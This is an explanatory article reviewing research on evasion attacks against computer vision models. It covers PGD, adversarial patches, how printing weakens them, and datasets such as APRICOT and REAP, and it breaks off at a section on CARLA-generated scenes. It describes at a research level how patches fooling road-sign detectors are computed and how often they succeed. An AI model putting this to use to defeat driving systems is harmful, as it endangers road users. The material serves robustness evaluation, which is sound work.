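# Synthetic Datasets for Testing Physical Evasion Attacks on Computer Vision

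## Evasion attacks and why they are usually tested on altered photographs

A computer vision model is a program, today almost always a neural network, that takes in an image as a grid of numbers and returns a prediction about its content. An image classifier returns one label for the whole picture, such as "stop sign" or "tabby cat". An object detector returns a list of boxes, one around each object it finds, with a label for each. Both give each prediction a confidence score, usually between 0 and 1. Whoever deploys a detector sets a threshold, and the software discards any box that scores below it.

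An evasion attack is a change to a model's input, made after training, that causes a wrong output. Researchers call the model under attack the victim model. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the victim's architecture and trained weights, and can compute how each input value affects the output. In a black-box attack, the attacker works without this access, either by sending images to the victim and reading its outputs, or by building the attack on another model and hoping it also works on the victim, as such attacks often do.

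The change may be faint and spread over the whole image, or it may be a patch, a printable pattern that covers one area and has no limit on its strength. Brown and colleagues introduced the adversarial patch in 2017. *Filtered-ViT* (2025) describes their method using a function A(p, x, l, t), which rotates or scales a patch p by a transformation t and pastes it at location l onto an existing image x. The attacker then optimises p for its average effect over many images, locations and transformations, a technique called expectation over transformation.

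Anyone can print such a pattern and stick it on a road sign, so it matters what happens to the pattern outside the computer. To study this, researchers can use synthetic datasets, whose images are generated by software from a described or reconstructed scene with the attack placed on an object. Most research on evasion takes the simpler approach of changing the pixels of existing photographs.

### The standard digital attack

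Changing an image after its capture is called digital insertion. In the most common version the attacker looks for a small change δ that makes the model as wrong as possible. Wu, Tong and Vorobeychik (2019), in *Defending Against Physically Realizable Attacks on Image Classification*, write the problem as

$$\max_{\delta}\; L\big(f(x+\delta;\theta),\,y\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \|\delta\|_p\le\varepsilon .$$

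Here x is the original image, y its correct label, f the model with weights θ, and L the loss, a measure of error that training reduces and the attacker tries to increase. ‖δ‖<sub>p</sub> measures the size of the change. With p = ∞, the usual choice, it equals the largest change to any single pixel value, so no pixel value may change by more than ε.

The standard setting on small images is ε = 8/255. An ordinary image file stores each pixel as three whole numbers from 0 to 255, for red, green and blue, which researchers rescale to run from 0 to 1. A limit of 8/255 therefore lets each value rise or fall by at most eight levels. A red value of 120 can become anything from 112 to 128, a shift that people rarely notice.

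Projected gradient descent (PGD) is the workhorse for solving this problem. It builds the change up in small steps, and *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2020) gives the step in this form:

$$x_{t+1}=\mathrm{clip}_{x,\varepsilon}\big(x_t+\alpha\cdot\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(x_t,y))\big).$$

The step size α varies between papers. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) uses a tenth of ε, which is 0.8 of a level when ε is 8/255. Suppose a red value started at 120 and earlier steps have moved it to 127.6. The attacker runs the current image through the model, computes the loss, and works backwards through the network to get the gradient, the rate at which the loss would change if each input number rose slightly. Only the gradient's sign matters. If it is positive, the red value rises by 0.8 to 128.4, and if it is negative, the value falls to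 126.8. Since 128.4 is outside the permitted range, the clip function returns it to 128, which is the "projection" in the name. The attacker updates every number in the image this way at once, then repeats the process on the result. At this step size, a value needs at least ten steps to move from its starting point to the edge of its range, and common versions of the test run for 20 or 100.

The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of images or objects on which the attack works, normally counted only among those that the model recognises without it, since an attack cannot cause an error that the model already makes. *How Much Do $\ell_1$ Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?* (2026) counted only the 731 of 1,000 ImageNet images that its hardened classifier labelled correctly. In a worked example from the documentation of RobustBench, a public leaderboard and software library for attack-resistant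 classifiers, the model recognises 46 of 50 images and the attack makes it misclassify 19 of those 46, for a success rate of 41 per cent. The remaining 27 images give a "robust accuracy" of 54 per cent, because that measure divides by all 50. Papers report both figures, which are easy to confuse.

### Why the practice took hold

Labeled photographs were already available. ImageNet supplied many images for classifiers, and COCO supplied everyday scenes with a box around each object for detectors. A researcher with a new attack could download the images and a trained model and get a result the same day.

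Attacks on altered photographs are also easier to compute. One backward pass through the network yields a gradient for every number in the image, so the attacker knows whether to raise or lower each one. No comparable gradient is available for the physical steps of printing an image and photographing it on a street at dusk. Results are also easy to compare, because everyone alters the same images under the same ε.

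Scale is another reason to test on altered photographs. Much of the research uses them even for patches, the form of attack with the clearest physical use. *Benchmarking Adversarial Patch Selection and Location* (2025) describes PatchMap, a test of where on a picture a patch does the most damage. It places ten ready-made patches at every second pixel position, in three sizes, on all 50,000 ImageNet validation images, which would be impossible with stickers and a camera. *The Unseen Adversaries* (2026) also applies patches by computer, to a validation set of 5,000 ImageNet images, and finds that the accuracy of ResNet-18, a common small classifier, drops from 76.08 to 29.78 per cent.

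Finally, digital tests are attractive because they are meant to cover the worst case. The attacker knows the model's weights, sets each pixel exactly, and loses nothing to noise or distance. A model that withstands this attacker should also withstand any weaker one who makes the same kind of change.

RobustBench ranks models on this kind of test. Its standard test is AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that needs no tuning. As of April 2026, the top model for CIFAR-10, a set of tiny images in ten classes, classified 93.68 per cent of clean images correctly and 73.71 per cent under attack at 8/255. A model with ordinary training scored 94.78 per cent on clean images and 0.0 per cent under attack. The 2018 entry that made adversarial training (training on attacked images) popular scored 44.04 per cent under attack, so the field has improved by almost 30 points since then.

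Robust accuracy seems to have stopped rising, at least on the public leaderboard. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) examined all 186 hardened models in four RobustBench tracks and found none newer than 2024. On ImageNet, where the perturbation limit is a tighter 4/255, the best of them reached 62.12 per cent under AutoAttack and 78.80 per cent on clean images, 12.2 points below the best ordinary classifier. The robust figure may be slightly too high, because the model uses a method called MeanSparse, and RobustBench cut the best MeanSparse score on CIFAR-10 from 75.28 to 73.10 per cent after a stronger attack.

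The table is still the common reference. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) takes its classifiers from the table and measures them again at 4/255. The table's scope is deliberately narrow. According to RobustBench's *A standardized benchmark for adversarial robustness*, the maintainers began with small bounded changes because researchers had studied those most, and they planned to add other kinds later.

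### From the object to the model

A digital attack skips the steps between a physical object and the model's input. For a patch on a stop sign, a printer first turns the pixel values into ink, which cannot reproduce every colour on a screen. Sunlight or a street lamp lights the sign unevenly, a tree may shade half of it, and a passing van may hide a corner. The sign's size and shape in the image depend on the car's distance and angle, so a pattern computed at several hundred pixels across may cover only twenty. The camera's sensor adds noise. Software then crops the frame, resizes it to the dimensions the model expects, and rescales the pixel values before the model receives them.

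Liu, Singh and colleagues (2022), in *Synthetic Dataset Generation for Adversarial Machine Learning Research*, divide this path into four stages, from the real object to recognition by the model, and sort attacks by the stage at which each enters. A physical attack starts on the object and passes through every stage. PGD enters at recognition, after the light, lens and sensor have shaped the image. Liu and colleagues place DAPRICOT between the two, at preprocessing, because the dataset's makers estimated how the scene's light would shift a patch's colours and corrected the patch before pasting it into the image.

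In one of their pictures, a patch pasted onto a street scene sits in the shaded part of a pavement, but no shadow falls on it. They conclude that such attacks are often too powerful, because the attacker avoids the conditions that the model has to handle, and that these attacks alone are not a fair test of a defence. They propose putting the pattern on an object inside CARLA, a driving simulator, and letting the simulator light and project it with the rest of the scene.

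That a pasted patch looks wrong does not prove that a printed one would fail. Somebody has to print it and see.

### What survives printing

In an early study, *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection*, Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017) attacked YOLO, a fast and widely used detector. They photographed stop signs from a car window, computed attacks on the cropped signs, printed the results on A4 paper and photographed the prints from 0.5 and 1.5 metres. At those distances, the small prints stand in for full-sized signs a few metres from a car.

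Lu and colleagues' iterative attack, a close relative of PGD, stopped YOLO from detecting any of the signs in the cropped digital images. When the images were printed and photographed from half a metre, YOLO detected 29 per cent of the attacked signs and 65 per cent of the clean ones. At 1.5 metres it detected 27 and 28 per cent, so the attack had almost no effect. They also computed a "destruction rate", the share of successful digital attacks that stop working once printed and photographed, which rose from 32 per cent at half a metre to 86 per cent at 1.5 metres.

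However, a cruder one-step attack on a separate traffic-sign classifier did more harm from further away. Clean prints scored 67 per cent at half a metre and 30 per cent at 1.5 metres, while attacked prints scored 47 and 7 per cent. Lu and colleagues attribute this to the classifier attack's coarser pattern, which a camera can still resolve at a distance. The clean score of about 30 per cent at 1.5 metres is a weakness of the whole experiment, because it is hard to measure an attack's effect on a detector that already misses most unaltered signs.

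By December of the same year, three of the four authors had reversed this result. In *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors*, Lu, Sibai and Fabry (2017) built physical objects that fooled both YOLO and Faster R-CNN, a slower two-stage detector, though they needed large perturbations to do it. The earlier paper is still right that a test on a photograph from one position gives little evidence of how an attack will work against a moving camera.

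A more recent paper, *Towards an End-to-End (E2E) Adversarial Learning and Application in the Physical World* (Biton, Shams and colleagues, 2025), isolates the effect of printing by comparing digital and printed versions of the same patches. The researchers chose five objects: a car (a model 33 centimetres long in their later experiments), a stop sign, a bottle, a cup and a potted plant. They computed patches with two published attacks, DPatch against YOLOv3 and Robust DPatch against Faster R-CNN, using the default settings of a standard software library. They applied each patch to its object twice, once digitally and once as a sticker from an industrial printer that costs about $35,000. The camera was half a metre away. The figures are average confidence scores for the correct object.

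| Detector and attack | No patch | Patch inserted digitally | Same patch printed |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3, DPatch | 0.96 | 0.55 | 0.88 |
| Faster R-CNN, Robust DPatch | 0.98 | 0.77 | 0.93 |
| Both | 0.97 | 0.66 | 0.90 |

The digital patch lowered average confidence by 0.31, and the printed patch lowered it by 0.07, less than a quarter as much. The cup was the exception, with YOLOv3's confidence falling from 0.97 to 0.24 with the digital patch and to 0.58 with the printed one. For the potted plant, both detectors' confidence was slightly higher with the printed patch than without it.

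Biton and colleagues examined two possible causes of the loss of effect, colour changes and camera noise. They photographed three printed patches with three cameras and compared the photographs with the digital originals. 99.34 per cent of the pixels differed, and the largest difference in each comparison averaged 221 of the 255 possible levels. They also photographed a motionless scene every 30 seconds under constant laboratory light. On average, 78 per cent of the pixels changed from one frame to the next, and the largest change averaged about 75 levels. So the pattern that reaches the model differs from the one the attacker computed, and it keeps changing. These measurements are consistent with the loss of effect, but they do not show how much each cause contributes, since no trial varied one and held the other fixed.

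The comparison covers only ten pairs of detector and object, and its digital attacks were fairly weak. If a detector discards boxes scoring below 0.5, the digital patches would have hidden the object in two of the ten pairs, the cup and the plant from YOLOv3, and the printed patches would have hidden none. Printing might have weakened a stronger attack less, or one designed to allow for the printer's colours.

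Biton and colleagues then computed patches using the real scene. A projector threw the current pattern onto the object, a camera recorded the result, and the attack updated the pattern from that recording. Against YOLOv3 with a single camera lens, this reduced confidence in the stop sign to 0, whereas a printed version of a digitally computed patch had left it at 1.00. The comparison does not isolate the effect of including the camera in the optimisation, because a projector also adds light to the scene and can outshine the surface. Still, it shows that a patch that works in a digital test may fail when printed, and that such a failure does not mean the detector can resist other physical attacks.

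### What a digital bound covers

Digital testing is still appropriate when the attacker controls the pixels. For example, someone who uploads an altered picture to a website with an image filter sends it as a file, so no camera or weather affects it. A digital test reproduces this attack, except for any resizing or compression the site applies.

Small perturbations also allow proofs of robustness, which physical trials cannot provide. A failed attack shows only that one search found nothing. RobustBench lists a 2020 defence that scored 18.50 per cent under AutoAttack but only 7.40 per cent under a stronger attack. Verification guarantees that no change within ε alters a model's answer on a given image. One small network on the CIFAR-10 table has a provable robust accuracy of 32.24 per cent and scores 32.64 per cent under AutoAttack, so its true robust accuracy lies between those figures.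 The guarantee comes with a large loss of accuracy, as the network labels only 44.73 per cent of clean images correctly. But it covers changes from any source, including ink, glare and malicious software, if the result stays within eight levels of the original at every pixel.

Changes in the physical world rarely stay within eight levels. Biton and colleagues took laboratory frames 30 seconds apart, with no attack under way, and the frames still differed by far more than that somewhere in the image. A guarantee about one file therefore does not extend even to the next photograph of the same scene.

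Patch attacks exceed the limit on how much each pixel may change, but they leave most of the picture alone. Turning a black pixel white moves it by 255 levels, about 32 times the usual limit. Because a bounded attack may instead change every pixel slightly, safety against one kind of attack does not imply safety against the other. *(De)Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Defense against Patch Attacks* (2020) cites an attack called LaVAN that cut ImageNet accuracy to 0 per cent with a square of 42 by 42 pixels on images of 299 by 299, which is 2 per cent of the area. Bounded attacks are harder to carry out physically because, as *Robustness Verification against Patch Attacks via Group-Lasso Semidefinite Relaxation* (2026) points out, they would mean altering everything in the camera's field of view.

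Wu and colleagues took models trained to resist small perturbations and attacked them with patterned eyeglass frames, which cover 6.5 per cent of a face image, and with stickers on stop signs. Under strong attacks with the frames, the accuracy of the best adversarially trained face recogniser fell below 40 per cent. Randomised smoothing, a defence that averages the model's answers over many noisy copies of the input, fell below 20 per cent even under fairly weak ones. On the stop signs, smoothing kept slightly over 60 per cent accuracy and the best adversarial training less than 50. The same models did much better against the small perturbations they had trained for, which suggests that the training had worked but had prepared them for a different attack. Wu and colleagues added the frames and stickers digitally and did not model viewpoint or printing, so their attacker had an easier job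 than a real one.

*PBCAT* (2025) finds that training a detector on bounded noise still improves its resistance to patches. Its training method combines small patches with faint noise over the whole image. Training on small patches alone did poorly against adversarial textures, which are patterns that cover a much larger part of an object, and doubling the patch size in training made the detector more vulnerable to several attacks.

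Guarantees against patches exist too, but they need a different bound, on area. *Certified Defenses for Adversarial Patches* (2020) introduced the first, using interval bound propagation, which computes the range of outputs a network can give for a range of inputs. *(De)Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Defense against Patch Attacks* offers another, for square patches of a given size. Both hold for every pattern inside the patch, so they should cover a printed patch as well as one pasted in digitally, whatever the printer does to it, as long as the light and the rest of the scene stay as they were in the certified image. The patch's size is harder to guarantee on a road, where a patch on a sign fills more of the frame as the car approaches.

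## Photographing printed patches or rendering them into real photographs

Researchers have two ways to include the effects of printing, lighting and the camera in a test while still using real photographs. They can print patches, place them in ordinary surroundings and photograph them. Or they can render a patch onto an object in an existing photograph, with the slant and brightness it would have if it were really there. A simulated scene is worth building only if it allows something that these two methods do not.

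### Sixty patches and twenty photographers

*APRICOT* (Braunegg, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2019) contains 1,011 photographs of 60 printed patches in public places, indoors and outdoors. The patches attack Faster R-CNN and two faster detectors, SSD and RetinaNet, all trained on COCO. They are designed to make the detector report an object that is not there, whereas many patch attacks on detectors are designed to hide one. A car that detects a nonexistent vehicle may brake or swerve, which can be as dangerous as missing a real one.

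For each detector, the researchers computed one circular and one square patch for each of ten COCO categories, among them apple, cat, laptop and person. They used expectation over transformation:

$$\hat p=\arg\min_{p}\;\mathbb{E}_{x\sim X,\;t\sim T}\Big[L\big(f_\theta(t(x,p)),\,y'\big)\Big].$$

Here x is a random COCO image and t is a random placement of the patch p on it, at any rotation and at a size between 5 and 50 per cent of the image. The attacker wants the detector f to report the target category y′, so the search lowers the loss L instead of raising it. The search ran for 500 steps per patch. No placement tilted the patch away from the camera.

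The team printed the patches ten inches across on matte card. Twenty volunteers each received three at random and photographed them with their phones in the summer of 2019, in at least five places, varying the distance, angle and composition. Each patch appears in 10 to 42 photographs, and every photograph contains one patch, labelled with a bounding box. Nobody measured the camera angle at the time, so three annotators later judged it by eye. They all agreed on about 70 per cent of the photographs.

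The volunteers' surroundings were full of real objects, so Braunegg and colleagues needed a rule for deciding which detections to attribute to the patch. They count a detection if its confidence exceeds 0.30 and its box overlaps the patch's box by at least 0.10, measured as the area the boxes share divided by the total area they cover. They discard any box more than twice the size of the patch's, so a bench with a patch lying on it does not count. The attack is "targeted" if the detector reports the intended category, and "untargeted" if it reports any category.

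For comparison, they also inserted each patch digitally into 15 COCO images. The table gives success rates, in per cent, for patches tested on the detector they were made for.

| Detector | Targeted, inserted | Targeted, printed | Untargeted, inserted | Untargeted, printed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 50 | 17 | 89 | 43 |
| SSD | 23 | 6 | 70 | 20 |
| RetinaNet | 39 | 3 | 78 | 29 |

For Faster R-CNN, the fall from 50 to 17 per cent seems to come from the size of the patches and not from printing. The inserted patches covered 5 to 25 per cent of the image, while a typical photographed patch covers about 2 per cent. Of the 344 photographs of Faster R-CNN patches, 333 show a patch that fills less than a tenth of the frame. In that size group, the printed patches produced the intended object in 15 per cent of photographs and the inserted ones in only 7 per cent of images. The untargeted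 rate still halves within the group, from 80 per cent for inserted patches to 41 per cent for printed ones, although the printed patches are probably smaller there too.

The untargeted figures also lack a control. Braunegg and colleagues noticed that circular patches tended to produce kites, umbrellas, frisbees and doughnuts, while square ones produced televisions, handbags and books. A colourful disc might look like a frisbee to a detector without any attack. The volunteers did not photograph a plain or randomly coloured card in the same spots, and Braunegg and colleagues suggest using COCO images where an experiment needs pictures without a patch. The attack gain is therefore unknown, because it is the failure rate with the attack minus the failure rate without it under the same conditions. More recent physical work is more careful about this. *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using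 Dynamically Optimized Clusters* (2025) describes laboratory trials under controlled lighting, where a screen in front of a life-sized cardboard figure shows the attack, then random noise, then plain black.

### Using the same photographs again

A photographic dataset has the great advantage that anybody can run a new detector or defence on it. Six years later, Ma, Aldeen and colleagues (2025) ran newer builds of the same three detectors on APRICOT's 873 test photographs in *DisPatch*, and found attack success rates of 42.4 per cent untargeted and 8.2 per cent targeted. Their defence, which redraws the image with a generative model and replaces the regions that change most, cut these rates to 24.8 and 1.3 per cent.

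Ma and colleagues call their undefended results consistent with the originals. The pattern is similar, but the untargeted rate for Faster R-CNN rose to 58.9 per cent. The photographs had not changed, so the difference must come from the detectors, the scoring or the subset of photographs.

A serious test of a defence also needs patches designed by an attacker who knows about the defence and is trying to get round it. APRICOT cannot provide these, because its patches date from 2019 and any new patch would have to be printed and photographed. A low success rate for APRICOT's patches is therefore weak evidence that a defence would withstand such an attacker.

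Pintor, Angioni and colleagues (2022) built *ImageNet-Patch*, a mostly digital dataset for testing image classifiers, with a small physical check. They jointly optimized ten patches against three older classifiers, so that the patches would also work on others, and pasted each patch onto 5,000 ImageNet images. They then printed the patches and photographed each one on a joystick, a sandal and a lemon, in three placements per object, for a total of 90 photographs.

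With printed patches, the share of images given the attacker's label fell from 26 to 10 per cent, from 43 to 23, and from 61 to 34 on the three classifiers used to make the patches. It rose from 11 to 16 per cent on Inception v3, which was not used to make them. Pintor and colleagues suggest that print quality and ambient light may explain the general drop. But the photographs also showed only three objects, while the digital test used thousands of varied ImageNet images. AlexNet, one of the three older classifiers, recognised only 32 per cent of the three objects without a patch, against 56 per cent of the ImageNet images. The check shows that printed patches can work, but it is too small to show how much printing weakens them.

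### Drawing a patch onto a real road sign

*REAP* (Hingun, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2022) renders patches into real photographs. It contains 14,651 road signs in 8,433 images from Mapillary Vistas, a collection of street photographs from around the world. Each sign has its own position, perspective and lighting parameters, so software can draw any patch onto it.

To find a sign's shape, the software starts with a mask from Mapillary that marks the sign's pixels. It traces the mask's edge and takes its convex hull, the shape a rubber band would make around it, which removes small dents caused by labelling errors or a branch in front of the sign. It then tries to fit an ellipse. If the ellipse fits poorly, the sign is not circular, and the software fits a polygon instead. A separate classifier predicts the type of sign. If the prediction does not match the fitted shape, a person inspects the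 sign.

From the fitted shape the software takes four key points: four chosen corners, or for a circular sign the ends of the ellipse's two axes. These fix a perspective transform, which sends a point (u, v) on a flat, front-facing sign to a point (x, y) in the photograph:

$$x=\frac{au+bv+c}{gu+hv+1},\qquad y=\frac{du+ev+f}{gu+hv+1}.$$

The transform has eight unknowns, and each key point gives two equations, so four points are enough. A triangular sign has only three corners, so Hingun and colleagues set g and h to zero for these signs, which leaves an affine transform with six unknowns. This transform can stretch and slant the patch but cannot make the far edge shorter than the near one.

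They specify patch sizes in inches by assigning each type of sign a standard size from United States guidelines. The sizes are approximate because the photographs come from many countries and some signs exist in several sizes.

The lighting step, a counterpart to DAPRICOT's colour correction, changes each pixel value P of the patch, on a scale from 0 to 1, to

$$P_{\text{relit}}=\alpha P+\beta .$$

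The software sets β to the 20th percentile of the pixel values on the real sign, and α to the 80th percentile minus the 20th. For example, if a shaded stop sign has percentiles of 0.15 and 0.55, β is 0.15 and α is 0.40. White in the patch falls from 1 to 0.55, and black rises from 0 to 0.15. A strong red with red, green and blue values of 0.9, 0.1 and 0.1 becomes 0.51, 0.19 and 0.19, so the difference between its red and green values shrinks from 0.80 to 0.32. On a sunlit sign with percentiles of 0.10 and 0.90, the same red would become 0.82, 0.18 and 0.18, a difference of 0.64.

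After relighting the patch, the software warps it into place and blends it with the photograph. It applies the same warp to a mask marking which part of the sign the patch covers, and interpolation softens the mask's edges. An attacker can compute gradients through all these steps and so optimise a patch as it appears in the photographs.

The lighting formula is too simple to reproduce some effects. It uses one α and one β for the whole sign, so a shadow across half the sign does not darken half the patch. It also applies the same α and β to red, green and blue, so a yellow street lamp does not turn the patch yellow. If a sign is almost entirely white, its two percentiles may be close together, and the formula then gives a small α and reduces the patch's contrast even in full sun.

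### How realistic the drawn patches are

To choose between rendering methods, Hingun and colleagues took 44 pairs of photographs of real signs, with and without a printed patch. The pairs cover 11 signs, one for each shape and size class, in four scenes with different light. They rendered the patch onto each photograph that lacked it and compared the result with the photograph of the printed patch.

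The perspective transform placed the patch's corners with an average error of 1.13, compared with 1.35 for an affine transform and 1.72 for shifting and resizing alone. For lighting, the percentile method had the lowest average pixel error at 0.110, slightly below 0.113 for a polynomial fit. An error of 0.110 is about 28 levels on the 255-level scale, more than three times the eight-level limit in the standard digital attack. Patches rely on much larger changes, though, and may tolerate this error.

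The researchers chose the 20th percentile because it gave the lowest error on these same 44 pairs, so the error on new signs may be somewhat higher. They also tested the lighting with the patch's true position supplied by hand, which keeps position errors from adding to colour errors. More importantly, the test compares corners and pixels rather than a detector's outputs for the real and drawn patches. Small digital attacks show that a model can give different outputs for two pictures that look alike. Running the detectors on the 44 pairs would have taken little work and checked this much more directly.

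### What patches did to the sign detectors

Hingun and colleagues tested Faster R-CNN, YOLOF (a single-pass detector) and DINO (a newer, transformer-based one), all trained on road signs. The attacks are white-box, but the attacker must use a single patch for each class of sign, which seems a reasonable model of somebody who prints a batch of stickers. An attack succeeds if the detector misses the sign or gives it the wrong label.

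The main version of REAP has 100 classes of sign. Faster R-CNN failed on 4.3 per cent of signs without a patch and 15.4 per cent with a 10 by 10 inch patch, an attack gain of about 11 percentage points. The gain was 15 points for YOLOF and 18 for DINO. The gain is well defined here because each patched image has an unpatched version that is otherwise identical.

A simpler version, REAP-S, sorts the signs into 11 classes by shape and size. Hingun and colleagues used it to compare their method with what they regard as common practice. To reproduce that practice, they pasted one standard drawing of each sign at random positions on background photographs, rotated it by up to 15 degrees, and both computed and tested patches on the resulting images. Against Faster R-CNN, a 10-by-10-inch patch succeeded on 73.1 per cent of these synthetic signs and 39.2 per cent of the signs in real photographs.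 The rates were 88.6 and 38.9 per cent for YOLOF, and 56.9 and 28.0 per cent for DINO.

The "synthetic" pictures here are made by digital insertion, which pastes a standard sign onto backgrounds without a light source, shading or a three-dimensional scene. The gap is therefore not direct evidence about a simulator such as CARLA. Hingun and colleagues criticise simulators for the labour of building varied scenes and for their lack of realism, but they did not test one.

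The results also varied greatly by class. The table shows eight of the 11 classes for Faster R-CNN. The second column gives the estimated share of the sign's face that the patch covers, calculated from the standard sizes.

| Sign class | Share covered by patch | Success on synthetic signs | Success on real photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square | 18% | 100.0% | 80.1% |
| Triangle | 18% | 99.5% | 65.7% |
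| Small rectangle | 23% | 100.0% | 62.0% |
| Medium rectangle | 9% | 50.8% | 34.0% |
| Octagon | 9% | 97.5% | 27.7% |
| Circle | 15% | 98.8% | 26.2% |
| Large rectangle | 6% | 84.8% | 10.2% |
| Upside-down triangle | 10% | 16.4% | 3.8% |

Hingun and colleagues conclude that attack success on the synthetic signs predicts neither the success rate on real signs nor how the sign classes rank. Their figures support the claim about success rates. Attacks on circles and squares both succeed close to 100 per cent of the time on the synthetic signs, but 26 and 80 per cent of the time in real photographs. The claim about ranking looks too strong, at least for this detector and patch size. The rank correlation between the two measures across classes is about 0.85, where 1 would mean identical rankings. The synthetic test seems to identify correctly which signs are hard to attack, but to distinguish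 poorly among the rest because almost every attack on them succeeds.

The headline figure of 39.2 per cent is an unweighted average over classes, so 133 pentagons count as much as 7,971 circles. Weighting each class by its number of signs would lower it to about 32 per cent.

Lighting explains a large part of the gap. When the researchers skipped the relighting step, the attack's success rose by 14 points on Faster R-CNN and 23 on YOLOF. Replacing the perspective transform with shifting and resizing had a much smaller effect on mean average precision, a detection score that covers all confidence thresholds. It lowered YOLOF's score under attack from 47.4 to 46.0, while skipping relighting lowered it to 30.6.

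Because the results depend so much on lighting, they also depend on the lighting formula. Using the 5th percentile instead of the 20th lowered YOLOF's score to 41.7, and using the 30th raised it to 50.4. This one setting, which the researchers chose based on pixel error on 44 pairs, therefore shifted the score across a range of almost nine points.

Hingun and colleagues also conclude that patches threaten road signs less than earlier work suggested. This holds for the smaller patches, but with two patches of 10 by 20 inches, the attack on REAP-S succeeded on 82 to 86 per cent of signs for the three ordinary detectors. They say that earlier studies used patches of about this size. They argue that such large patches would attract attention, which may be true, but a patch only has to stay up until a car passes.

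### Adversarial training and the worry about weak attacks

The researchers then trained the detectors on signs with patches and repeated the tests. On the 100-class version, the hardened Faster R-CNN failed on 3.1 per cent of signs without a patch and 3.8 per cent with a small one. The hardened YOLOF failed on 21.0 and 22.5 per cent respectively, but still failed on 57.7 per cent of signs with two large patches. Oddly, the hardened DINO failed on 9.4 per cent of clean signs but only 1.8 per cent of patched ones. Hingun and colleagues suspect that it had overfitted to some of the patches it saw in training.

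Low attack success can mean that the defence works or that the attack is poor, so the researchers ran several checks. Adding random colour changes and noise while computing the patches made almost no difference. They also gave the attacker an unrealistic advantage by computing a separate patch for every sign, with exact knowledge of how it would appear in the photograph. On REAP-S this raised the attack's success rate from 5.1 to 16.0 per cent against the hardened Faster R-CNN, from 17.7 to 28.2 against YOLOF, and from 0.1 to 2.7 against DINO.

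In principle, this attacker sets an upper limit on all the others. But it required so much computation that the researchers ran it for 100 steps instead of 1,000, and because the search stopped early, their results do not establish that limit.

As another check, Hingun and colleagues tested patches computed against one detector on a different one. These borrowed patches usually did worse than patches made for the detector being tested, which they took as a sign that the attacks were working properly. However, patches made for the hardened YOLOF succeeded on 7.0 per cent of signs against the hardened Faster R-CNN, compared with 5.1 per cent for patches made for Faster R-CNN itself. A white-box attack should do at least as well as a borrowed patch, so the white-box attack on Faster R-CNN had not found the best patch.

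Finally, Hingun and colleagues covered the signs completely with a 50-by-50-inch patch. The ordinary detectors failed more than 99 per cent of the time. The hardened DINO failed on 66 per cent of signs in REAP-S, where the classes are mostly shapes and a covered sign still shows its outline. It failed on 78 per cent in the 100-class version, where the outline reveals less about the class. They think the detector may have learned to rely on shape, but acknowledge that the attack may have been too weak. They conclude only tentatively that the hardened detectors are robust, and the evidence does not support a firmer conclusion. The tests used no printed patches, so the success rates on real signs are still predictions.

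### One condition at a time

APRICOT records an angle for nearly every photograph, but the photographs differ in so many other ways that it is hard to tell from them at what angle a patch stops working. Faster R-CNN reported some object in 42 per cent of the head-on photographs of its patches and in 78 per cent of the severely angled ones. The steep angle may have helped the attack, but there are only nine severely angled photographs in that group, and they show different patches in different places, at other distances and in other light. Any of these differences could explain the higher rate, and nobody can go back and photograph the same scenes from the front.

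REAP does better because it lets researchers change the patch and keep everything else the same. They can compare two designs, or a large patch with a small one, on the same signs. But they cannot move the camera, so to study distance they would have to compare signs that appear small with signs that appear large, and these are different signs on different streets. In *AdvScene*, a method for testing patches in reconstructed scenes, Yuan and Zhang (2026) likewise object that each photograph in both datasets fixes one pose, distance, light and background.

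A careful photographer can vary these conditions separately, but the number of pictures needed grows quickly. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (2025) tested 30 kinds of printed patch at five light levels, at distances of three, six and nine metres, and at angles from −90 to 90 degrees. The trial produced 540 frames, an average of 18 per patch. Light and distance alone make 15 combinations, which leaves little more than one angle per combination. Attacks weakened as the light got brighter.

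REAP's lighting formula also can't simulate a change in lighting across a whole scene. A researcher could set α and β to the values of a sign at dusk and render a darker patch, but the sign under it and the street behind it would still be in daylight.

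## Building a simulated scene that can be generated again

A simulator can change the lighting of a whole street to dusk because it computes each image from a description of the scene. The description contains the shape of every object as a mesh of small triangles, the colour and shine of each surface, the position of the sun, and the position and direction of each camera. To make an image, the software works out which surface is visible at each pixel and how much light that surface sends to the camera. It then moves the people and vehicles forward by a fraction of a second and repeats the calculation.

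The same calculation produces exact labels. The software records which object it drew at each pixel, so it can also output an instance segmentation mask, an image in which each pixel holds an object's identity instead of a colour. The smallest rectangle around an object's pixels is its bounding box. The camera angle is one of the simulator's inputs, so nobody has to judge it by eye, as APRICOT's annotators had to.

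Most of this work uses CARLA, an open-source simulator built on the game engine Unreal Engine. A server runs and renders the world, and a client, usually a Python script, places people, cars and sensors in it and collects the sensor data. CARLA lights everything in a scene by the same rules, but these only approximate real light because game engines simplify reflections and indirect light to run fast.

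### From a configuration file to images and labels

Liu and colleagues at Intel and MITRE, a non-profit research organisation, built their dataset generator on CARLA. Their work was part of GARD (Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception), a programme of the US defence research agency DARPA. A single configuration file describes the map, weather, people, vehicles and sensors. A program called the data saver reads the file, starts CARLA, builds the scene and stores the recordings. Another program, the annotator, turns the recordings into labels.

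The available sensors include colour cameras, depth cameras (which record the distance to the surface at each pixel), lidar and radar. A sensor can stay in one place, ride on a vehicle or pedestrian, or move by itself. A sensor that moves by itself can travel in a straight line between two points, rotate within a set range of angles, jitter at random, or do all three at once. A fixed sensor can also rotate and jitter, which roughly imitates a shaking camera. Unlike real devices, several sensors can occupy exactly the same point, so a colour image and a depth image line up pixel for pixel.

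The annotator writes labels in two formats, kwcoco and MOTS (Multi-Object Tracking and Segmentation). Kwcoco adds the order of video frames to the boxes, categories and masks of the COCO format. MOTS stores masks and object identities as text or PNG images. Testing an object detector requires only the boxes in each frame, but testing a tracker, which follows objects through a video, also requires labels that identify the pedestrian in frame 100 as the same person in frame 101.

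### Two pedestrians and 300 frames

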